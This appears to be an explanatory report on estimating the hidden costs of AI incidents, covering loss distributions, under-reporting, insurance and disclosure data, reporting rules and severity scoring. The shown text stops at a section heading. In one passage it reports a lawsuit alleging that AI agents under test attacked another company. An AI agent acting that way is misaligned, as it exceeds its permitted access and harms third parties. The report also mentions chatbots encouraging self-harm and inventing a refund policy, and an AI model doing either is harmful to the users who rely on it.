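# Estimating the full cost of AI incidents when losses are hidden

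## What a loss distribution is and how losses stay hidden

An AI incident is a case of actual harm that an AI system caused or helped to cause. The harm can be an injury, a false accusation of fraud, a deleted database or a lost contract, and much of it could in principle be expressed in money. Insurers need such figures to set premiums, courts to set damages, and regulators to decide which risks a company may take, but the available figures are poor. In *Mapping the unknown*, a post for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Alfi and Cone (2026) concluded that nobody knows the total scope or true financial impact of AI incidents, because nobody tracks them consistently. American companies have to discuss AI risks in their public filings, but mostly do so in generic language. Anyone estimating the full cost therefore has to start from an incomplete record and work out what is missing.

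### From a crash to a set of accounts

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, ran over the woman and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California gives this account in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It gave the regulator a video that showed the dragging, but did not correct the written account in a second report ten days after the crash.

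The costs came out in pieces over more than two years. California took away Cruise's driverless permit within weeks, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported. By January 2024 the company had laid off about a quarter of its workforce (Fortune, 2024). General Motors' 2023 annual report includes a $0.5 billion charge for "Cruise restructuring" in a list of reasons for higher costs, between engineering and freight. The victim's settlement became public in May 2024 only because an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter disclosed it. *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* (Mathews, 2024) put the sum at $8–12 million. A consent order with NHTSA added a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and the criminal case over the false report ended in November 2024 with a $500,000 fine.

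A month later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, at a cost of another $0.5 billion, reported in *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025). Whether to count that cost as a loss from the crash is a matter of judgement. GM attributed the decision to the considerable time and resources the work would still need, in *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), and Cruise had been losing money since long before the crash. Investors also sued. A judge released GM and its top executives from that suit in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026), but the investors were still seeking class certification that June, according to Law360's page on *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

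The crash cost the company $10–14 million if we count only the settlement and the two federal penalties. If we include both charges, it cost more than $1 billion, roughly a hundred times as much. The evidence doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. Neither includes what the woman suffered beyond her settlement, any treatment costs the public hospital did not recover, or the wages laid-off staff lost while they looked for work.

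### Frequency, severity and the trouble with averages

Actuaries split the cost of a class of accidents into two parts. Frequency is the number of incidents in a period, written N. Severity is the cost of a single incident, written X. The aggregate loss for the period is the sum

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

and the loss distribution gives the probabilities of all possible sizes of loss, either for one incident (the distribution of X) or for a whole year (the distribution of S). If the severities all follow one distribution and do not depend on N, the expected annual loss is simply the expected number of incidents times the expected cost of each. An AI actor, in what follows, is an organisation that provides or deploys the AI system involved. Cruise was one.

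N is hard to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes the problems of running a public catalogue of more than 750 incidents. Its working definition includes near misses, such as self-driving cars that ran red lights. The European Union's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both require actual harm, as does the definition used here. It can also be unclear how many incidents an event contains. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has no clear start or end, and an editor can enter it as one incident or as one for every family. The choice leaves S unchanged but splits one enormous X into many moderate ones, so two databases with the same facts can have different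 average costs per incident.

A made-up year with 100 incidents shows what the distribution adds to the average.

| Cost of each incident | Number of incidents | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 60 | $0.6 million |
| $100,000 | 30 | $3 million |
| $2 million | 9 | $18 million |
| $100 million | 1 | $100 million |
| All | 100 | $121.6 million |

The mean is $1.2 million. The median, the cost that half the incidents do not exceed, is $10,000. Similarly, the 90% quantile, the cost that 90% of incidents do not exceed, is $100,000, and the 99% quantile is $2 million. No incident in the table costs close to the mean, and a single one makes up 82% of the total. If each incident has a 1% chance of being that large, independently of the others, about 37% of years with 100 incidents will contain no such loss. In those years, the average would be near $0.2 million even if every loss were recorded.

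A loss distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large losses make up much of the total. The usual model is a power law, in which the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to x to the power −a. The tail index a measures how quickly that probability falls as x grows. Making x ten times larger makes a loss above it about 32 times rarer when a is 1.5, but only ten times rarer when a is 1. At a = 1 the mean is also infinite. Real losses are finite, but when the mean is infinite, the average of the recorded losses never stabilizes, because eventually a new loss is large enough to move it. Estimating a from a handful of large losses is also difficult.

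In cyber insurance, a few claims have already pushed a year's losses above premiums. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, cite a survey of the French market for policies sold through brokers, where the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) was 167%. Without 4 of the 182 claims, or about 2%, the ratio would have been 85%.

An average alone is therefore not enough for insurers, courts or regulators. An insurer has to survive bad years as well as typical ones, so it needs more capital when losses vary more, even if the expected loss is the same. It can cap what it pays, but Lopez and colleagues point out that choosing a sensible cap requires understanding the policyholder's true loss, so they model the whole loss rather than only the insured part. A court awards compensation to a particular victim, whose loss may be a hundredth of the average or a hundred times it. A regulator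 who wants to keep the chance of a billion-dollar disaster below some level needs to know the probability that a loss exceeds a billion dollars, and a mean of $1.2 million is compatible with a wide range of values for that probability.

### Costs, transfers and losses

"Cost" has so far covered several different things, and adding them together carelessly gives a meaningless total. The cost to the AI actor is everything the organisation pays or forgoes because of the incident, including fines. The loss to a victim is the harm before any compensation. A transfer, such as a settlement or a fine paid to the state, moves money from one party to another without using anything up. The cost to society is the sum of everyone's net losses, in which transfers cancel out.

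Suppose an AI system injures someone, causing a $10 million loss. The actor settles for $8 million, and each side spends $1 million on lawyers.

| In millions of dollars | AI actor | Victim | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Settlement | −8 | +8 | 0 |
| Lawyers | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Net | −9 | −3 | −12 |

The incident cost society $12 million, which is the $10 million injury plus $2 million in lawyers' fees. Adding the $8 million settlement would bring the total to $20 million, but it would count $8 million of the injury twice, once when it happened and again when the actor paid for it. The lawyers' fees belong in the sum because they pay for time that people could have spent on something else.

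Where nobody has measured the victim's loss, the settlement amount can still serve as a rough substitute, as long as it isn't added on top of an estimate of the same loss. The $8–12 million in the Cruise case presumably reflects the injuries, but also the company's wish to end the matter and perhaps the share of blame that lay with a driver who had fled. The $2 million in federal penalties is a cost to Cruise but not to society, while the work of updating 950 cars is a cost to both. Restructuring charges usually combine transfers, such as severance pay, with real losses, such as equipment scrapped early.

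Third-party loss is loss borne by anyone other than the AI actor, whether or not anyone compensates them for it. In the table, it is $11 million before the settlement and $3 million after. Anyone giving an estimate has to state which figure they are using.

### How the record bends the distribution

Let f(x) be the true density of incident costs, meaning the relative frequency of incidents of size x, and let r(x) be the reporting probability, the chance that an incident of that size enters the record under study. The density of costs in the record is then

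g(x) = r(x) f(x) / ∫ r(u) f(u) du

or, more briefly, recorded density is proportional to reporting probability times true density. The integral at the bottom is the share of all incidents that reach the record.

If r is the same for every size, say 20%, the record holds too few incidents but has the right shape. The mean and median are right on average, and multiplying the recorded total by five corrects it. If r changes with x, the shape is distorted. Suppose that only 10 of the 60 smallest of the 100 incidents above are ever recorded. The recorded mean doubles to $2.4 million and the median rises tenfold, while the total barely changes. An analyst who knows that r is one in six for these small incidents can correct the distortion by counting each recorded one six times.

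Suppose instead that all the small incidents are on record and the parties to the $100 million one keep it confidential. The mean drops to about $0.2 million and the total falls by 82%. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the record contains no incident of that size to reweight. Where r is zero, the data contain no information about f, so estimating it there requires outside evidence or an assumption.

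A more basic difficulty is that the record reveals only g, the product of r and f, and many different pairs of r and f give the same product. A database may contain few small losses because they are rare or because people don't bother to report them, and the record alone can't distinguish the two. Every correction therefore needs information about r from outside the record. r also depends on the kind of harm as well as its size. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings and found that the filings covered half of the incidents, but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation.

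Losses stay hidden in several ways, and the Cruise crash partly illustrates each. The event may be unknown. NHTSA did learn of the crash, but a database built from Cruise's written reports would have included the collision, which a human driver started, and omitted the dragging, which the car's own software caused. The amount may be unknown, as the size of the settlement was until an unnamed person disclosed it. The amount may also not be final. The investors' suit was still open in June 2026, so nobody could yet state the ultimate loss, which is an incident's total cost once every claim is closed.

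A loss can also fall on others and never appear in the AI actor's accounts. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that during testing, 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) notes that in such a break-in, the targeted company pays for the cleanup. The state is seeking civil penalties, which would raise OpenAI's costs but would not by themselves repay Hugging Face.

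If an event or its cost is unknown, its point is missing from the distribution. The formula above describes this directly, with r as the chance that both the event and its cost are on record. If the recorded amount is provisional or leaves out other people's losses, the point is there but in the wrong place, usually too low. A reporting probability can't correct this error, so we need a separate estimate of how far each recorded amount is from the full amount.

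### Cyber risk as the nearest precedent

Cyber insurers met most of these problems earlier. Security specialists built many of the incident databases to make systems safer, and the economic consequences are often missing. Where figures exist, Lopez and colleagues find that the samples are skewed. The French survey leaves out most small firms because they rarely use brokers, and a widely used international survey does not make clear how it chose its respondents. Cyber and AI losses are both heavy-tailed, and both can accumulate, meaning that one cause produces many losses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of underlying models account for more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one model could produce thousands of claims at once, and those incidents could not be treated as independent.

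The precedent is weaker in two respects. First, AI systems change faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a loss history several years long mostly covers systems that are no longer in use. Second, frequency and severity may be moving in opposite directions. In Trout and colleagues' rough index, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they warn that the data are noisy. Over a similar period, the worst cases went from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths, so an average across those years would hide both trends.

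AI failures can also look like normal output. The victim of a ransomware attack knows about it because the attackers lock files and demand payment. But when Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy, the answer read like any other from the airline. A customer who loses money by believing such an answer may never learn that an AI system was at fault, and so never report the incident.

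## Incidents that never enter the public record

Incidents can also go missing after someone has noticed them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it, and get that record to a person who reports it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if 70% of incidents passed each filter, only about 12% would pass all six, even though no single filter would seem especially strict.

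### How the databases find their cases

Researchers mostly work with three public collections, all of which depend on the press. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who send in articles. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors simply read about an incident and pass the article on. Human editors then group the articles into incidents. They record alleged harms and do not rule on every factual claim. In a May 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) put the number of reports at 6,173, when the database held roughly 1,460 incidents.

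The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also has human curators. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 1,478 entries from the repository, each supported by a news article.

The OECD's monitor is automated. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events that involve AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards (where harm could plausibly follow but hasn't) and unrelated news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the system adds articles to an event for four days, so later articles are likely to become a separate entry. This partly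 explains why the monitor held 9,218 incidents in spring 2026, about six times as many as the AI Incident Database.

A press-based record can overcount and undercount at once. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases were left after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. They then used OpenAI's published figures to estimate that about 4 million conversations had gone wrong in this way. That estimate assumes that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and many of those conversations may have led to no injury. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the monitor contains almost none of the cases.

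Harms to some groups are much less likely to enter the public record than harms to others. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found none in which a child gave their own account. Every account came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

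How likely a loss is to be reported depends on its size and on how many people share it. A faulty model that overcharges a million people by $50 each causes a $50 million loss, but each victim has little reason to pursue a claim. A single accident that caused the same loss would probably make the news.

Press attention also changes over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research that found coverage per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while fatal accidents became rarer. Anyone counting accidents from newspapers would have underestimated the decline. The direction is less clear for AI. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

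### What companies tell their investors

Company filings could fill some of the gaps, because the companies know more than the press does. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, tested this using 9,001 incidents from the three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 AI actors to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and humans checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether it had ever disclosed a risk of that type.

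| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The share of incidents covered by filings depends heavily on the kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, which include wrong answers, crashes and security holes, but only 2% of harms to social systems. For example, when Google changed its search algorithms in November 2024, traffic to independent Turkish news sites fell by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings contained no risk of that type before or after. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

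These figures overstate how much companies disclose, because a filing counts as covering an incident if it mentions the right type of risk, even in a general sentence written years earlier. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which was still private, had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but mostly because companies began to list more AI risks in general. Only about 1% of incidents led a company to revise its risk section to mention what had happened.

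People disagree about which risks companies should have to disclose. The SEC applies a standard of financial materiality, under which a company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Defenders of this standard argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue, so a rule written for investors will capture it. They can also argue that securities law is meant to protect investors, and that protecting the public should be left to AI regulation. Supporters of impact materiality want companies to disclose risks to the people they affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. They can cite American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The European Union's sustainability rules require both kinds of disclosure, an approach known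 as double materiality.

*Whose Risks Count?* suggests that a company bears the cost of harm to others only when somebody can make it pay. Victims of discrimination or privacy violations can complain or sue, and filings cover fewer than half of those incidents. That is still a far larger share than for harms to society as a whole, where usually no individual has a claim. Fraud also fits the pattern, since filings omit 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involve deepfake scams on platforms that American law largely shields from liability for what users post.

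But the researchers observed disclosures, not costs. If a type of risk is missing from the filings, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed a large loss. The filings are a reasonable guide to the AI actor's own costs only in the first case, and they are a poor guide to third-party losses in both.

Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. Investors judge a loss against the whole company, so a $50 million loss that could ruin a start-up may be immaterial to a company the size of Amazon or Apple. An analyst who collects losses from filings would therefore tend to miss large losses at the largest companies, even if every company followed the disclosure rules.

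All 1,901 incidents had already reached a public database through the press. The study measures how many of them also appear in the filings, but it can't measure how many incidents appear in neither.

### What insurance claims reveal about cyber incidents

Measuring what a public record misses requires a second record that is close to complete. Cyber insurers have one, because a company that hides an attack from the public will usually still tell its insurer to claim the money. *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari, Dallal and Whitman, 2022) used insurers' records to estimate that databases of publicly reported events contain only about 3% of American cyber incidents.

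They compared the claims on more than 30,000 US insurance policies with a commercial collection of more than 100,000 public incidents. For companies of a given revenue, they calculated

under-reporting factor = (claims per policy-year) / (public incidents per company)

A factor of 20 means that for every incident on the public record, about 20 have happened. The factor was above 100 for companies with low revenue and close to 1 for the largest. Small companies are far more numerous, which is why the overall share of incidents on the public record is so low. Among companies with the same revenue, ransomware was about seven times as under-reported as hacking. The researchers think this is probably because companies had to report breaches of personal data but did not have to report ransomware.

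Even the insurance claims are incomplete, because insurers don't hear about losses below the deductible. The researchers also had too few claims to study every combination of revenue, industry and type of attack, so they assumed that each has a separate effect and multiplied the effects together. For retailers with revenue above about $10 million, this gives a factor below 1, which would mean that the public record contained more incidents than happened. *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents* concedes that the assumption may not hold there. The database of companies also contains too many very small firms, which may inflate the factor for the smallest companies. The 3% figure is therefore uncertain, but these errors alone are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference between small and large companies.

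Insurance claims show that incidents at large companies are more visible, but it does not follow that large losses are more visible too. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that listed companies disclosed themselves with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Their post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), summarises the results.

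| Average fall in share price | Company disclosed at once | Company withheld, outsiders discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Within three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Within a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

Share prices fell about five times as much for cyberattacks that companies withheld as for those they disclosed. Part of the difference could be a penalty for the concealment, since investors who learn that managers hid one problem may suspect others. But the withheld attacks were also more severe, according to the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the number and type of stolen records. Amir, Levi and Livne estimate from the price movements that managers disclose an attack only once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

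This finding may not extend to attacks that nobody discovered. Outsiders may be more likely to notice severe attacks, which would make the ones that stayed secret milder than those in the sample. Still, the result is a warning for AI, because a company that deploys an AI agent and loses a database has the same motive to stay silent, and that motive is stronger when the loss is large.

### Why one reporting rate is not enough

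The following invented example shows what happens when the reporting probability rises with the size of the loss.

| Cost of each incident | True number | Share reported | Recorded number | True cost | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 900 | 2% | 18 | $45 million | $0.9 million |
| $1 million | 90 | 20% | 18 | $90 million | $18 million |
| $50 million | 10 | 90% | 9 | $500 million | $450 million |
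| All | 1,000 | 4.5% | 45 | $635 million | $469 million |

The public record contains 4.5% of the incidents but 74% of the total cost. The mean cost of a recorded incident is $10.4 million, about 16 times the true mean of $0.635 million, and the median is $1 million, compared with a true median of $50,000.

Suppose an analyst learns from a good survey that only 4.5% of incidents become public, and divides the recorded total of $469 million by 0.045. The result is $10.4 billion, again about 16 times too high. The uncorrected total was much closer. The 4.5% figure is accurate, but it describes mostly small incidents, and the analyst has applied it to a total that comes almost entirely from large ones. Multiplying public cyber losses by 33 because of the 3% figure would be the same mistake.

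The remedy is the reweighting introduced earlier, in which each recorded incident counts as the inverse of its own reporting probability. If xᵢ is the cost of recorded incident i and r(xᵢ) is the chance that an incident of that size enters the record, the estimates are

number of incidents = Σ 1 / r(xᵢ)

total cost = Σ xᵢ / r(xᵢ)

Each of the 18 small incidents on record then counts as 50, each medium one as 5, and each large one as 1.11. This recovers the 900 small, 90 medium and 10 large incidents, and the true total of $635 million. If the probability that an incident is recorded depends on something other than size, such as the company's revenue or the country, the analyst has to base the weights on that instead.

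In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. If the true probability for the smallest incidents was 1% instead of 2%, the 18 recorded incidents would represent 1,800, and the total number of incidents would nearly double, but the total cost would rise by only 7%, to $680 million. If instead the probability for the largest incidents was 45% rather than 90%, there would have been 20 of them, and the total cost would rise by 79%, to $1,135 million. Most of the uncertainty about the cost comes from a few large incidents that may have stayed secret, and Amir, Levi and Livne found that reluctance to disclose was strongest for large incidents.

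Chance adds some error even if all the reporting probabilities are right. If incidents enter the record independently, the standard error of the estimated cost in this example is about $57 million, or 9%. The standard error of the estimated number of incidents is 21%, because each small incident on record counts as 50. If the reporting probability were one in a thousand, one article more or less would change the estimated number by a thousand.

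### Comparing two incomplete lists

Without a nearly complete record like the insurers' claims, researchers can try to estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two incomplete records. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then later catch a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample is marked, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of the population. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to lists of patients.

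For incidents, let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the two lists and m the number of incidents on both. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Two lists of 100 incidents each, with 20 in common, would suggest that 500 had happened. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other, that every incident was equally likely to get onto a given list, and that the analyst can recognise the same incident in both.

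AI incident databases violate all three assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues think the sources of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably overlap substantially. If both databases draw on the same newspaper stories, m is too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case where two databases contain the same 100 incidents, the formula gives a total of 100, which excludes every incident that the press ignored.

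Unequal chances of being reported cause a similar error even when the lists are independent. If two lists are drawn independently from the 1,000 incidents above, each with the reporting probabilities in the table, each list will have about 45 incidents. The overlap will be about 12, mainly because eight of the large incidents are on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 168. The estimate misses more than 800 incidents, nearly all of them small.

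Applying the formula to each size of incident separately would solve this in theory. But the expected overlap for small incidents is 0.36, and about 70% of the time the two lists would share no small incidents, so the formula would divide by zero.

Errors in matching have the opposite effect. If the OECD monitor splits one crash into three entries and the analyst fails to link them to the single entry on the other list, the monitor's list is too long and the overlap too small, so the estimate is too high. These opposing errors don't reliably cancel. Capture-recapture would be more credible with lists produced in different ways, such as insurance claims and hospital records, but only for harms that could have appeared on either.

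### Are incidents growing more slowly than use?

The trend might be easier to estimate than the level, because a reporting probability that stays constant cancels out when one compares two years. The index by Trout and colleagues mentioned earlier uses this idea. They average four series on incidents: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on, for example, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. They compare this average with an average of several measures of use, including the number of ChatGPT users and what businesses spend on access to AI models. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%.

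The result doesn't depend on any single series. When the researchers removed one series at a time, the ratio in 2025 was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, compared with 20% when all series were included. The ratio rose in only one of the 45 combinations with one or two series removed, and that combination had almost no data for 2023.

The biases are harder to deal with, because removing a series doesn't remove an error that all of them share. In simplified form,

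recorded incidents = use × incidents per use × reporting probability

so the ratio of recorded incidents to use falls if AI becomes safer, but also if a smaller share of incidents gets reported. For the whole decline to be an illusion, the reporting probability would have had to fall by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues do suspect that under-reporting is growing, since a chatbot's mistake is no longer news. Some errors go the other way. AI companies that invest more in detecting misuse will find more of it, and their figures include harm that they prevented. Nor are the measures of use reliable, as reasoning models consume far more text per question than older ones did.

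Better data exist for self-driving cars, because companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Reports per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, roughly 40% in a year. The researchers partly extrapolated the distances from company announcements, but the crash count doesn't depend on press attention. For the chatbot conversations about self-harm, they estimate a fall of around 45% per conversation. The index implies a fall of about 55% a year. All three estimates are rough, but they cover different systems and all show a decline, so it seems likely that AI did become safer per use.

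A lower incident rate does not necessarily mean a lower total cost. Crashes still nearly doubled because the cars drove more than three times as far. An index of incident numbers also gives a deleted file the same weight as a death. Firms have the strongest reasons to keep failures private in the uses that matter most to insurers, where companies let AI agents act on their behalf.

### Who has to report, and who sees the reports

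Mandatory reporting would directly raise the probability that an incident is reported, and the crash data show how useful that can be, but most AI systems are not subject to such a requirement.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | High-risk duties postponed |
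| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | Similar events | State authorities | From January 2027 |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Specified crashes | NHTSA, which publishes the data | In force |

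Article 73 should eventually matter most for ordinary incidents, since it applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that decide on jobs or credit. But an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 will therefore probably produce few reports before then. Mengesha and colleagues also criticise the definition of a serious incident, which leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

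SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only a few companies and the most extreme events. In the invented example above, they would provide no information about the 900 small incidents and probably little about the rest.

Apart from the crash data, none of these rules makes the individual reports public. In Europe, the reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers' own incident files are also closed to outsiders, who can't analyse what went wrong or hold the company to account without them. Companies will probably report more candidly if their reports can't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but this secrecy means that the public databases will keep depending on the press.

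A regulator with confidential incident reports could still do what the cyber researchers did with insurance claims. It could check how many of the reported incidents also appear in public databases, calculate the probability of public reporting by size and type of harm, and publish only those rates. Independent researchers could then use the rates to weight the public record without seeing the confidential files. The published rules don't require any authority to do this.

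Cybersecurity offers a broader model. A 2022 US law requires companies in critical sectors to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to a federal agency (P'ng, 2025). The insurance data had shown that ransomware was the most under-reported type of attack.

A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee a complete record. Pilots in Greece told interviewers that fear of blame and career damage kept them from reporting incidents, according to a study cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*. Only 57% of 269 commercial aviation accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report, even though crashes are hard to hide and there are international rules for investigating them.

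## Incidents on record without a cost, and what breach-cost studies teach

An incident can be public and well documented and still have no recorded loss amount. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020 in a commercial database, and only 4,667 of them (3.5%) had a recorded loss amount. Contributors to the AI Incident Database are asked who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed, but not what the harm cost. If loss amounts were as rare there as in the cyber data, about 50 of its roughly 1,460 incidents would have one.

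### Where the amounts go

Some amounts are missing from the record because settlements are confidential. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who blamed the chatbots for their children's suicide or self-harm. One plaintiff was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. The parties did not disclose what the companies would pay.

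Whether a settlement becomes public depends on legal procedure as well as its size. In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The sum is public because a city spends public money. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors in 2025 is public because a judge has to approve a class settlement. Neither reason usually applies when a private company settles with one family.

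Arbitration hides amounts earlier in the process. Many consumer contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator, and usually only the parties learn the award. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried to force her family's claim into arbitration and had argued that its terms capped its liability at $100. Even a published award under such a cap would reveal almost nothing about the harm.

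Other costs are never recorded separately. If engineers spend a month repairing what an AI agent broke, the accounts show their normal salaries. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a large retailer whose AI forecasting, inventory and warehouse systems ran on a platform that failed. Distribution centres went back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. The insurer Allianz handled the case as a cyber-related outage, although Michael Daum, the head of its AI claims centre, thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

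Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but it is not among the top 20 causes of loss in the claims data. Part of the reason is that insurers file AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability. Allianz's *AI Risk* also describes a large "grey area" of losses in which AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. Daum calls the confirmed losses the tip of the iceberg. He may be right, but nobody has measured the grey area, and Allianz has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells insurance against such losses.

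Fraud is an exception, because a bank transfer has an exact amount. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 after fraudsters used a deepfake video call to deceive an employee in Hong Kong. A sample of AI incidents with known costs will therefore contain too many frauds and too few repairs, injuries and wrongful refusals.

Company filings have not supplied the missing costs. Oxford Economics and the technology company HCLTech searched the SEC's database of filings, along with published reports and articles, for AI incidents in American finance. Alfi and Cone present as the result a template for recording costs, with fields for the type of incident, its cause, its direct and indirect impacts, the kind of AI and the part of the business that used it. They had not yet tested it with people in the industry. A common template would make the amounts comparable, but companies would still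 have to fill it in.

### Severity scores

For most AI incidents, the closest available substitute for a cost is a severity score. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents in the AI Incident Database from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of ten categories of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The categories come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

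In the tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model assigns the scores. The tool first sends all the reports on an incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which summarises them and lists the harms by category. In a second request, the model rates each harm using only this structured list, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. It also writes a short justification for every decision so that a person can trace mistakes.

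In spot checks, the classifier's rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. The company Arcola AI now runs the classifier, and MIT reports that its ratings agree with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other.

The scores are good enough for finding the severe cases among thousands of reports and for grouping similar incidents, but they can't replace dollar amounts. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so adding scores across categories has no clear meaning. Averaging them within a category is also misleading, because it treats one catastrophe as equal to five negligible incidents. If each point stood for a tenfold difference in cost, a two-point error would put the estimate off by a factor of 100, and even a correct score would leave a tenfold range. The model's scores are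 also based only on the reports, so they can't account for a settlement that no journalist found.

### Four ways to cost a data breach

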